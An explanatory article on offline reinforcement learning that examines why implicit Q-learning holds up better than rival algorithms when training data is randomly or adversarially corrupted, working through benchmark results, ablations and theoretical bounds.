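# Why implicit Q-learning tolerates corrupted offline reinforcement learning data

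## Offline reinforcement learning and how corrupted data is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. In the usual, online form, the program acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. This suits fields where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, but it makes the program depend on the quality of the data. Real data contains errors because sensors drift and people type in wrong figures, and someone may also tamper with it on purpose.

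Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is an offline algorithm that Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). They designed it to solve a different problem, described below, but its performance drops less than that of most rival algorithms when part of the data is corrupted.

### Transitions, returns and values

A doctor treating high blood pressure adjusts a patient's medicine over many visits. At each visit, the doctor takes readings (the state, s) and chooses a dose (the action, a). The reward, r, measures how well the patient does afterward, and the readings at the following visit are the next state, s'. Each record (s, a, r, s') is called a transition, and a hospital archive might hold a million of them. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. The behavior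 policy is the one the doctors followed when they created the records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), uses medical treatment as an example because it would be unacceptable to let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

The aim is to learn a policy with a high discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments below, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

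Two quantities estimate that return in advance. Q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and V(s) is the return to expect from state s as such. A recursion connects them. On average over the next states that may follow,

Q(s,a) = r + γV(s').

The value of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A program can therefore learn about long-term consequences from single transitions, without seeing a whole course of treatment. The network that estimates Q is called the critic, and the number it is trained to match is called the Q-target.

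### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed record

Classic Q-learning assumes that the program will act as well as possible from the next state onward, so its target contains a maximum:

r + γ max Q(s',a'), taken over every possible action a'.

In offline learning, that maximum leads to overestimation because many of the actions it covers are unseen, meaning the dataset has no example of them in that state, and the critic's estimates for them are unreliable. Suppose three doses are possible at the next visit and each is truly worth 10. The archive covers one of them, which the critic correctly values at 10. No doctor ever gave the other two to such a patient, and the critic's estimates for them are 14 and 6. Those estimates are right on average, but the maximum is 14, so the target for the earlier visit is about 4 too high. The policy also learns to prescribe the overvalued dose.

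An online program would soon try that dose, get a worse result than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline program can't try it, so the errors build up over training, as Levine and colleagues explain. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) bounds this build-up. The error in Q(s,a) after one round of training is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the previous round's largest error over next actions. If each round adds an error of at most δ, the bound climbs toward δ/(1−γ), or 100δ when γ = 0.99.

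In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, on recordings of an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The resulting policy earned negative returns while the critic's estimates grew to very large positive numbers. Adding more data did not close the gap between the estimates and the actual returns, which rules out ordinary overfitting. *RobustRLlib*, an October 2026 benchmark by Chen, Hu and colleagues, still lists optimistic values for unsupported actions among the central challenges of offline learning.

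The damage is limited because the next state s' in the target comes from the dataset. During training, the critic is therefore evaluated on unfamiliar actions but never on unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues state this as a general property of these algorithms, but it holds only if the recorded next states are real.

### How the compared methods respond

Behavior cloning (BC) avoids the problem because it does not estimate values. It uses supervised learning to copy the recorded actions and ignores rewards, so it seldom does much better than the policy that produced the data.

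Three of the other methods keep the critic and make it pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*) adds a term to the critic's training that lowers the values of actions the current policy favors and raises the values of recorded actions. Under the paper's assumptions, the policy's estimated value then falls below its true value, which is safer than overestimating it.

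EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) uses many critics and takes the smallest of their estimates. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, explain why this works. The critics have all trained on the recorded actions, so their estimates for those actions are similar, but their estimates for unseen actions vary more. Taking the minimum therefore lowers the estimate more for unseen actions. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the minimum is roughly their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation, and the multiple grows with the number of critics. Taking the minimum without further changes needed 500 critics on one dataset. EDAC trains the critics to differ from one another and needs about a tenth as many. MSG, the method of *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), also uses an ensemble to make its estimates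 pessimistic, but each critic learns from its own target instead of a shared one.

Sparse Q-learning (SQL) and IQL learn only from recorded actions. They don't need to lower the values of unseen actions because they don't use the critic to evaluate those actions while learning values. *AlignIQL* (2024) describes SQL as a reinterpretation of IQL within a broader mathematical framework.

All of these methods handle actions that are missing from the dataset, but none handles data that has been corrupted.

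### The corruption test

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) investigated that second question for all six methods in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, presented at ICLR 2024. They used three tasks from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. In each task, a simulated robot must move forward. HalfCheetah runs on two legs, Walker2d walks on two and Hopper hops on one. For each task they used the "medium-replay" dataset, which contains the experience a SAC agent gathered during training and so mixes clumsy early attempts with moderately competent later ones. They chose it because they considered it closer to real data than polished demonstrations.

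They then altered 30% of the transitions, one element at a time. That share is the corruption rate. The corruption scale, which they set to 1, limits how far each value may move. The random form of the test works as follows, with λ standing for a fresh uniform draw between −1 and 1 for each dimension of the state or action:

| Altered element | Value that replaces the recorded one |
|---|---|
| Observation (current state) | s + λ × standard deviation of s in the dataset |
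| Action | a + λ × standard deviation of a in the dataset |
| Reward | a uniform draw between −30 and 30 |
| Next state (the papers say "dynamics") | s' + λ × standard deviation of s' in the dataset |

Scale 1 therefore allows a shift of at most one standard deviation. The typical shift is closer to 0.58 standard deviations, because a uniform draw between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√3. Reward corruption is much more severe because it replaces the original value with an unrelated one. Yang and colleagues widened the range to 30 because they had noticed that offline algorithms tend to cope with small random changes to rewards.

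The test corrupts the current state s and the next state s' independently. In a clean dataset, the next state of one transition is also the current state of the following one, so corrupting one copy leaves the other intact. Observation corruption misrepresents where an action was taken, while next-state corruption misrepresents where it led. This distinction exists only for methods that treat transitions as separate records. Decision Transformer learns from whole sequences and stores each state once, so the two kinds of corruption are the same test for it.

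The tests also include adversarial corruption, in which the changes are chosen to do harm. Yang and colleagues trained an EDAC agent on clean data, then used its critics to search, within the same limits, for the altered states and actions with the lowest estimated value. To corrupt rewards, they flipped the sign.

Every method trained on the altered data and then ran in the clean, unaltered simulator. The reported figures are averages over four random seeds, on a normalized scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100:

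100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

Other papers often use "robustness" to mean something else. Chen and colleagues, for instance, disturb the environment while the trained policy is in use. Tests of corrupted training data also differ. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) reuses the observation formula above for its offline data, but *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) uses a newer set of tasks called OGBench and changes the data collection rule so that random actions replace 20% to 40% of the collected ones. Its scores are not comparable with those from Yang and colleagues' test.

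### Overall results

The table gives Yang and colleagues' averages over the twelve combinations of task and altered element. "Loss" is the average percentage drop from the same method's score on clean data.

| Method | Random: score | Random: loss | Adversarial: score | Adversarial: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| SQL | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
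| BC | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |

EDAC's fall is the most striking. Dividing each method's score by the share it retained suggests clean-data averages of about 75 for EDAC, 63 for IQL and 24 for BC, though these figures are rough because an average of percentages need not match a percentage of averages. By this estimate, EDAC drops from well ahead of IQL to level with BC, which ignores rewards. The ensemble methods can also suffer at corruption rates below 30%. On Walker2d, Yang and colleagues found EDAC and MSG highly sensitive to 10% corruption of any element except actions.

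BC's loss of 0.4% makes it look more robust than it is. BC uses neither rewards nor next states, so the corruption in six of the twelve combinations doesn't affect the data it learns from. BC also scores low even on clean data, so its score has little room to fall. Under random corruption, IQL still scores almost twice as high as BC on average.

IQL also leads on a second group of datasets, "medium-expert", which are half expert demonstrations. Under random corruption it averages 81.5 there, compared with 70.3 for SQL and 69.3 for BC. But Decision Transformer, whose results Yang and colleagues put in an appendix, averages 46.0 on the main random test, slightly above IQL. CQL also beat IQL, by 23.6 to 20.8, when they doubled the corruption scale in the adversarial test, which they did only on Walker2d and Hopper. Four seeds is also a small sample, and IQL's standard deviation across seeds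 reaches 18.8 points in one setting.

These scores date from 2023–24, and later work has relied on the ranking more than it has tested it. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) built on Yang and colleagues' code and call IQL a top performer in this setting, but they re-ran only IQL and a modified version of it. The comparison with CQL, EDAC and the other algorithms still depends on the original experiments.

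IQL's eight-point lead over the next-best method in the main table still needs explaining, because nothing in its design was meant to detect or discount false records. The averages also combine very different results for different types of corruption. IQL holds up comparatively well when rewards, actions or observations are wrong, though wrong observations lower its scores the most of the three. When next states are wrong, it does badly on Walker2d and scores barely above a random policy on Hopper. Yet observation and next-state corruption apply the same kind of noise, at the same scale, to the same share of the data, and differ only in which of the transition's two states receives it.

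## How implicit Q-learning learns from recorded actions only

The numbers IQL trains on help explain the uneven results. The algorithm consists of a critic Q(s,a), a second network that estimates the state value V(s), and a policy. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine arrive at this design by modifying a simpler method where it falls short.

### Using the next recorded action

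The simplest way to avoid ordinary Q-learning's maximum over next actions is to use whichever action the dataset records at the next step. If the archive shows that the doctor gave dose a' at the following visit, the Q-target becomes

r + γQ(s',a').

This is the target of SARSA, an older algorithm named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. With this target, the critic never has to estimate the value of a dose that nobody gave. Training minimizes the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the target. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so the critic learns the average return that follows a dose when the same doctors keep treating the patient in their usual way.

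Values based on the doctors' usual choices also reflect their mistakes. If only one doctor in ten chose the right dose at the second visit, the value of the first visit mostly reflects the other nine, even though a program could learn to choose the right dose every time. A policy that picks the action with the highest value improves on the doctors for only one step, because each value predicts the outcome if the doctors choose every later action.

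Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a small U-shaped maze. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, other moves earn nothing, and a quarter of moves end in a random place. The dataset contains one perfect route and 99 random ones. Values based on average behavior shrank too quickly with distance from the goal, and the policy built on them was poor. IQL's values stayed close to the correct ones.

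The same gap appears in Ant Maze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a program must join pieces of several recorded routes to reach a goal. Over six Ant Maze datasets, Onestep RL, which relies on the values of average behavior, scored a total of 125.3 points, while IQL scored 378.0. On nine datasets of running and hopping robots, which contain many nearly optimal runs, Onestep RL scored 684.6 and IQL scored 692.4. The main corruption tests also use running and hopping robots, so looking several steps ahead helps IQL less in those tests than it does in Ant Maze.

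### An expectile in place of the maximum

To look further ahead, the target must include the value of the best action that the behavior policy sometimes takes in the next state. Searching the dataset for that action rarely works, because when states are lists of continuous measurements, almost every state occurs only once, with a single recorded action. IQL instead trains a network to predict a value near the top of the range of recorded values, and relies on the network to pool information from similar states.

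That point is an expectile, an asymmetric version of the mean. Its loss function is

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²,

where u is the observed value minus the estimate, and 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.7, the loss multiplies the squared error by 0.7 when the observed value lies above the estimate and by 0.3 when it lies below. Guessing too low therefore costs more than guessing too high, and the best estimate sits above the mean. At τ = 0.5 the two multipliers are equal and the expectile is the mean.

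*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) defines the expectile as the value at which τ times the total distance to the values above it equals (1−τ) times the total distance to the values below it. This definition makes the expectile easy to calculate by hand. The paper credits Newey and Powell with the idea and the name.

Suppose the archive contains three doses for one kind of patient, equally often, and the critic values them at 0, 1 and 2. For an expectile m between 1 and 2, the balance at τ = 0.7 is

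0.7 × (2 − m) = 0.3 × [(m − 0) + (m − 1)],

which gives m = 1.7/1.3, or about 1.31. The mean is 1. Raising τ to 0.9 gives 1.73, and raising it to 0.99 gives 1.97, close to the maximum of 2.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, for any random quantity with a bounded range, the expectile tends to the top of the range as τ tends to 1. They argue that expectiles rise with τ but cannot pass the top of the range, so they must converge, and that their limit is the top. They then show that, if the networks fit their targets perfectly, V(s) tends to the value of the best action the behavior policy ever takes in s, assuming equally good choices at every later step. IQL can thus approach the result of Q-learning without taking a maximum over unseen actions, which is why they call it implicit.

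In practice τ is set well below 1, because high values make training harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for Ant Maze and 0.7 for the running and hopping robots. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that a high τ cut IQL's total score on the robot tasks by 16.2%.

### Why the state value needs its own network

Training a single critic with the expectile loss on r + γQ(s',a') would fail to distinguish good actions from good luck. The next state depends partly on chance, so a high target may come from a mediocre action that happened to turn out well.

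Suppose, ignoring rewards and discounting, that dose A leads to a state worth 10 half the time and a state worth 0 otherwise, while dose B always leads to a state worth 6. B is better, since A is worth 5 on average. But the 0.7-expectile of 0 and 10 is 7, so a critic trained on expectiles of single outcomes would assign A a higher value than B.

IQL avoids this by splitting the work. The critic averages over outcomes, and only then does V take an expectile over actions. In the example, the critic learns 5 for A and 6 for B, and V becomes 5.7. The loss for V is

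L_V = average over recorded (s,a) of |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s),

and the loss for the critic is an ordinary squared error:

L_Q = average over recorded (s,a,r,s') of [r + γV(s') − Q(s,a)]².

Training alternates between the two losses. The Q in the first loss is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which gives V a more stable target. IQL trains two critics and uses the smaller estimate. The critic's target does not use the next action a'. It uses V's estimate of what a good recorded action would be worth in the next state.

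### From values to a policy

Nothing so far tells the program what to do. IQL obtains its policy by weighted imitation, copying the recorded actions as behavior cloning does but counting some far more than others. The policy π minimizes

L_π = − average over recorded (s,a) of exp(β × [Q(s,a) − V(s)]) × log π(a|s).

The term log π(a|s) rises as the policy gives the recorded action a higher probability. The exponential is the weight on this term, and the difference inside it is the advantage, which is how much the recorded action's estimated value exceeds the state's. When β is 0, every weight is 1 and the method is plain behavior cloning. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the recorded actions with the highest estimated values.

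Yang and colleagues set β = 3, τ = 0.7 and γ = 0.99 in all their experiments. They also used a deterministic policy, which gives one action for each state. The imitation loss then becomes the weighted squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. When the data was corrupted, this version generally did better than the original, in which the policy is a normal distribution over actions.

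With those settings, the three doses receive these weights:

| Critic's value | Advantage (value − 1.31) | Weight exp(3 × advantage) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.31 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.40 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 8.0 | 95.0% |

The values differ by only a point or two, but the policy imitates the best dose almost exclusively.

In IQL, the policy does not affect the learned values. Neither L_V nor L_Q contains π, so Q and V would be the same with a bad policy or no policy at all. In CQL and EDAC, by contrast, the current policy supplies the next action, and the critic's value estimate for that action enters the critic's next target. A policy that drifts toward an overvalued action can therefore make the overvaluation worse.

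Because of this separation, the policy can train either alongside the value networks or after they have finished. Kang and colleagues report that the official code trains them together, and that waiting until the values are final lowers the score by 16.3%. With either timing, the policy learns from the values and has no effect on them.

Another loop remains because V learns from Q, and Q learns from V at the next state. An error in either can therefore spread backward through the data, from each state to the one before it.

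### What one corrupted value does to the expectile

Since the expectile is IQL's most distinctive feature, it is a natural candidate for the source of the tolerance. A small calculation rules it out. Suppose a false record leads the critic to value the worst of the three doses at 10 instead of 0. The values are now 1, 2 and 10, and the balance becomes

0.7 × (10 − m) = 0.3 × [(m − 1) + (m − 2)],

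so m = 7.9/1.3, or about 6.1. One wrong value out of three has moved the estimate from 1.31 to well above anything the two sound values could justify. The mean moves less, from 1 to 4.3. The error also spreads, because V is now about 4.8 too high and the target for any visit that leads to this state rises by 0.99 times as much.

The expectile rises without limit as the false value grows. Each further point on the false value adds 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54 points, so a false value of 100 would bring the expectile to about 54.5. Errors in the other direction do less harm. If the 0 becomes −10, the expectile falls by about 1.8 and the mean by 3.3. At τ = 0.7, the expectile is therefore less sensitive than the mean to errors that make an action look worse, but more sensitive to errors that make it look better.

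Statisticians usually describe this sensitivity by comparing expectiles with quantiles. The 0.7-quantile is the value that 70% of the data fall below. It depends on the order of the values, whereas the 0.7-expectile depends on how far they lie from it. In *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022), changing only the tail of a distribution left the lower quantiles unchanged but raised every expectile. *Expectile Asymptotics* (2015) states that an expectile exists only if the distribution has a finite mean, a condition that quantiles do not need.

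The problem is worst when extreme values are common. *Retire* (2022) traces it to the squared error in the loss and proposes replacing the square with functions that grow more slowly for large errors, whereas IQL keeps the square.

Quantiles can resist false high values better than expectiles, but they also have limits. If ten actions are valued from 1 to 10 and the 1 is replaced with 1,000, the 0.7-quantile rises from 7 to 8, while the 0.7-expectile rises from about 6.5 to about 211. But the 0.7-quantile is resistant only while no more than 30% of the values are falsely high. In the three-dose example, one value in three is false, and the 0.7-quantile rises from 2 to 10. Replacing the expectile with a quantile would therefore protect IQL only where false high values are a small enough minority among similar states.

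Kostrikov and colleagues also considered quantiles, but they report in a footnote that expectiles worked "somewhat better", without giving figures. They add that an expectile needs only a small change to the squared-error loss that reinforcement learning programs already use. Both reasons fit the statistical literature. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric location-scale models* (2023) notes that the expectile loss can be easier to compute with because it is smooth everywhere, while the quantile loss has a kink at zero. In *An efficient hybrid approach of quantile and expectile regression*, Atanane, Mkhadri and Oualkacha (2025) describe a trade-off in which expectiles make better use of normally distributed data and quantiles are more robust to outliers. Kostrikov and colleagues compared the two for ordinary offline learning, so their preference is not evidence about which works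 better on corrupted data.

The tolerance must therefore come mainly from another part of the algorithm. Yang and colleagues removed IQL's components in turn and found evidence that this part is the imitation step.

### The cap on imitation weights

The imitation step appears even more fragile because it exponentiates the advantage. In the corrupted example, the false dose has an advantage of 10 − 6.1, or about 3.9, so its weight is exp(3 × 3.9), or roughly 129,000, compared with 8 for the best dose in the clean example.

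Most implementations prevent weights of that size. Kostrikov and colleagues state in their appendix that they cap the weight at 100. The open-source library d3rlpy has the same default, and RLinf's guide to its implementation, *RL with D4RL Benchmark*, gives the weight as min(exp(β × advantage), 100). With β = 3, the cap takes effect once the advantage exceeds ln(100)/3, or about 1.54. Yang and colleagues list β and τ in their settings for the corruption tests but no cap, so it is less certain that those tests used one.

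A cap greatly reduces the effect of one false record on the policy as a whole. The program updates the policy on batches of 256 transitions. If one of them is the false record and the other 255 have the average weight from the clean example, about 2.8, the false record accounts for 99.5% of the batch's total weight without a cap and about 12% with one. The capped record still has about 35 times the weight of an average record, but the other records together now outweigh it.

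The cap does little for patients whose record was corrupted. V has risen to 6.1 for them, so the truly best dose now has an advantage of about −4.1 and a weight of 0.000005. The false dose, even with its weight capped at 100, outweighs it by a factor of about 20 million. Capping large weights cannot restore weights that have become too small, so the policy will copy the false dose for these patients unless similar states in the archive correct it.

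How often the cap takes effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every advantage, which turns a weight of 8 into 64. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards in the robot tasks, dividing them by the gap in return between the best and worst recorded runs. Kang and colleagues also multiply the result by 1,000, and they found that IQL loses 17.2% of its score without rescaling. Whether an advantage of 1.54 is large depends on the reward scale, so the same β and cap can give more or less protection on another dataset.

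### What the design guarantees

During training, IQL never evaluates the critic Q on an unseen action, whatever the values of τ and β. The losses L_V and L_π use Q only at recorded state-action pairs, and L_Q trains Q at those same pairs.

The guarantee that IQL learns only from recorded actions covers whatever the file contains, including corrupted actions. If someone has altered a dose in the archive, IQL estimates the altered dose's value and may imitate it. The guarantee also ends with training. A deterministic policy that learns from doses of 2 and 6 with equal weights will output 4, a dose that perhaps no doctor ever gave and that the critic never evaluates.

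Implicit Q-learning uses only recorded actions, but it can still rely on value estimates for states it never trained on. The critic's target contains V(s'), the estimated value of the next state, and V trains only on states that appear in the dataset as current states. In clean data this seldom matters, because nearly every next state also appears as a current state. A corrupted next state usually does not, so V has not trained on the state whose value the critic's target uses.

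## Which part of the algorithm accounts for the tolerance

Yang and colleagues looked for the source of IQL's tolerance by removing parts of the algorithm and training the reduced versions on corrupted data from Hopper and Walker2d. They corrupted all four elements of the data, each at a rate of 10% and a scale of 1. Because they drew the 10% separately for each element, about 34% of the transitions (1 − 0.9⁴) contained at least one corrupted element.

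### The component-removal experiment

The baseline was standard IQL with τ = 0.7. One altered version set τ to 0.5, which turns the expectile into the mean.

Another version removed expectile regression and the V network. Its critic learned from the target r + γQ(s',π(s')), where π(s') is the action the current policy would take in the next state. Its policy still imitated recorded actions, weighted by exp(Q(s,a) − Q(s,π(s))).

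The last version kept both value networks but dropped imitation. Instead, it used the critic's gradient to find which small change to the policy's action would raise the critic's estimate, then adjusted the policy in that direction.

| Version | Does the policy imitate? | Where training applies the critic to the policy's own actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | Yes | Nowhere | Best of the four |
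| IQL, τ = 0.5 | Yes | Nowhere | Below τ = 0.7 |
| No expectile regression | Yes | In the Q-target and the imitation weight | Below τ = 0.7 |
| Expectile regression with gradient climbing | No | In the policy's training | Nearly zero, well below BC |

Yang and colleagues conclude that expectile regression improves performance but that supervised policy learning (imitation) is the key to robustness. In this test, τ = 0.7 beat τ = 0.5, so the benefit of valuing good actions outweighed the higher expectile's extra sensitivity to falsely high values.

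### Why the experiment is inconclusive

The version that failed differs from IQL because its policy no longer copies recorded actions and can move to actions outside the dataset. Suppose the recorded doses range from 2 to 6, and the critic's estimates rise across that range. The estimates may well keep rising beyond 6, where there is no data to correct them. A policy that climbs the critic's gradient could then reach a dose of 10, while one that imitates the data would stay at or below 6. Unlike CQL and EDAC, IQL does not lower the critic's estimates for unseen actions, because it does not need that correction as long as it imitates.

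This kind of failure can also happen on clean data. Yang and colleagues report the comparison only for corrupted data, so it is unclear how much the corruption contributed to the near-zero score. If the same version also scored near zero on clean data, its low score on corrupted data would not be evidence about robustness.

The version without expectile regression is a partial check, because its Q-targets can include unseen actions while its policy is still trained by imitation. It did worse than standard IQL, but Yang and colleagues report no collapse, so unseen actions in the targets are not enough by themselves to cause one. But imitation also keeps π(s') close to the recorded actions, so the critic in this version never has to evaluate very unfamiliar actions. Kostrikov and colleagues note that IQL's policy step implicitly constrains the policy in this way. In IQL, copying recorded actions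 and avoiding unseen ones are largely the same mechanism, so removing imitation removes both.

A version that uses gradient ascent but penalizes departures from the recorded actions would help to separate them, especially if it were run on both clean and corrupted data. Yang and colleagues did not include one.

Yang and colleagues' results for other algorithms give mixed support to the emphasis on imitation. Decision Transformer, which learns its policy by supervised learning and has no critic, averages 42.7 under adversarial corruption, compared with 33.1 for IQL. CQL does not imitate, yet they describe it as nearly matching IQL when all four elements are corrupted, as in the component-removal experiment. Imitation is therefore not the only way to tolerate corrupted data. It is safer to conclude only that IQL depends on imitation to keep its policy away from overvalued unseen actions, because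 its critic has no protection against them.

### Sparse Q-learning as a counterexample

SQL is a useful comparison because it shares both of the features in question. It learns its values from recorded actions only, and Yang and colleagues class it, like IQL, as a weighted-imitation method. Haoran Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, even describe it as more robust than IQL "in noisy data regimes". (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, or unseen.)

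Under random observation corruption, however, SQL scores 4.1 on HalfCheetah, 0.6 on Walker2d and 5.2 on Hopper, while IQL scores 21.4, 27.2 and 52.0. BC beats SQL on all three tasks. IQL scored higher than SQL in all 13 comparisons under observation corruption that Yang and colleagues published, including those with adversarial changes, a doubled corruption scale and the medium-expert datasets.

Avoiding unseen actions is therefore not sufficient for robustness, and neither is weighted imitation. The comparison with CQL also supports this. *Sparse Q-Learning*, a workshop version of Haoran Xu and colleagues' paper, describes SQL as applying CQL's value regularization only to recorded actions. Under random observation corruption, CQL scores 9.0, 19.4 and 42.8, higher than SQL on every task. If unseen actions were the main danger, SQL should do better. The two algorithms differ in other ways,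 so this is not a controlled test.

SQL falls behind IQL mainly when observations are corrupted. With corrupted actions, SQL averages 64.1 over the three tasks and IQL averages 63.3. IQL's twelve scores on the main random test total 118 points more than SQL's, and about 91 of those points come from observation corruption. Some difference in how the two algorithms compute values or imitation weights must matter when observations are wrong. Haoran Xu and colleagues name sparsity in SQL's value learning as the main difference from IQL, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether sparsity causes the failure.

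### A bound on the damage

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that imitation accounts for the tolerance. Their theorem bounds the difference in return between the policy that IQL learns from clean data and the one it learns from corrupted data.

With unlimited clean data and a perfect network, weighted imitation would produce one particular policy, which can serve as a template:

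template(a|s) ∝ π_μ(a|s) × exp(β × advantage).

Here π_μ is the behavior policy, and ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. The template starts with how often the doctors chose each dose and gives more probability to the better doses. Corrupted data produces a different template, which combines the action frequencies in the corrupted file with advantages calculated from false rewards and next states.

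The proof divides the lost return into three gaps. They run from the policy trained on clean data to the clean template, from the clean template to the corrupted template, and from the corrupted template to the policy trained on corrupted data. The gaps between a trained policy and its template are ordinary imitation errors, which usually shrink as the dataset grows. The gap between the two templates is the corruption error, and the proof bounds it as follows:

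1. The performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, converts a gap in long-term return into differences between single decisions. The gap equals 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of one policy's actions, measured with the other policy's values. An action's value cannot exceed R_max/(1−γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward. The gap is therefore at most R_max/(1−γ)² times the average difference between the templates' action probabilities.
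2. Pinsker's inequality states that this difference is at most √(2 × KL). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two templates' probabilities.
3. That average covers the states that the corrupted template would visit. The proof replaces it with an average over the records in the dataset, which costs a factor of M, the coverage constant.
4. Suppose the corruption changes a record's expected Q-target by at most ζᵢ. This changes the imitation weight by a factor of at most exp(βζᵢ), and the logarithm in KL turns that factor back into βζᵢ.

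For β = 1, the result is

corruption error ≤ [2R_max/(1−γ)²] × √(Mζ/N),

where N is the number of transitions and ζ is the total amount of corruption. Each record adds two terms to ζ. One is 2ζᵢ, which measures false rewards and next states. The other is log ζ'ᵢ, which measures false observations and actions. The quantity ζ'ᵢ is the largest factor by which any action's frequency in that state differs between the corrupted data and the behavior policy. M is the largest ratio between how often a template would produce a state and action and how often its dataset contains them. If M is 50, the template relies on some situation 50 times as often as the dataset shows it.

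Imitation looks robust here because of the logarithm. If corruption makes an action 3,000 times as common as it should be, the record adds only about 8 to ζ. The exponential weights, which looked fragile in the previous section, also contribute only in proportion to the error in the Q-target. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action lacks this damping, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two actions and switch the policy entirely from one to the other.

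In the proof for general β, the term for rewards and next states has a factor of β. It therefore disappears for behavior cloning (β = 0), and at β = 3, the setting used in the experiments, it is three times as large as in the theorem.

### Where the bound stops being informative

Yang and colleagues show that the corruption error tends to zero if ζ grows more slowly than the dataset size N. But in their experiments the share of corrupted records is fixed, so doubling the dataset also doubles ζ. The ratio ζ/N stays the same, and the error term does not shrink.

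The constants are a bigger problem. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000, so the corruption term is 20,000 × R_max × √(Mζ/N). If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, returns lie between −100R_max and 100R_max, and no two policies can differ by more than 200R_max. The term is therefore informative only when

20,000 × √(Mζ/N) < 200, or Mζ/N < 0.0001.

If rewards cannot be negative, the limit falls to 0.000025. M is at least 1, because the template's frequencies and the dataset's frequencies both sum to 1. So even if each false record added only 1 to ζ, the bound would be informative only with fewer than 100 false records per million. The main experiments corrupted 30% of records, which is 3,000 times that proportion. At that level, the bound is about 55 times the greatest possible loss.

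The theorem's bound is even looser when next states are corrupted, because ζᵢ is defined as a worst case over all possible value functions, including ones that jump between neighboring states. If the state and action fully determine the next state, an error of any size in s' counts as R_max/(1−γ), or 100R_max when γ = 0.99.

The term for observations and actions makes the bound infinite if corruption produces an action that the behavior policy would never take, because the ratio ζ'ᵢ then has zero in its denominator. With continuous measurements, this can happen even without corruption. The definition uses the frequency of each action in each exact state, and in a state that occurs only once, every action but one has a recorded frequency of zero. The theorem suits problems with a small number of states that recur many times, unlike the robot tasks.

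The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes IQL has already found the optimal value function. It accounts for the error that a false record introduces into one Q-target but assumes that every later value in that target is correct. In practice, errors in V cause errors in the critic, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues defend the assumption in an appendix, but their argument requires unlimited data and τ close to 1. To cover heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are common, it also requires the Huber loss, which Robust IQL adds to ordinary IQL.

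The theorem assumes perfect values, so it cannot show whether value learning or imitation makes IQL robust. It offers a plausible explanation for why the imitation step dampens errors, but it doesn't explain why SQL does so much worse than IQL.

### What other theory permits

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who may replace a share ε of the records with anything. When the data covers only part of the problem, the loss of the paper's algorithm grows in proportion to √ε. Yang and colleagues note that their own bound matches this rate, since √(ζ/N) is at most √ε if ζ is at most εN. The match requires each false record to add no more than 1 to ζ, and it ignores the other constants.

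Some loss is unavoidable for any algorithm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the product of ε, the number of steps and the number of features needed to describe the problem. An attacker can cause such a loss by concentrating on rare data. If a dataset covers 100 combinations of state and action, the rarest makes up at most 1% of the records, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the records can alter every record of that combination.

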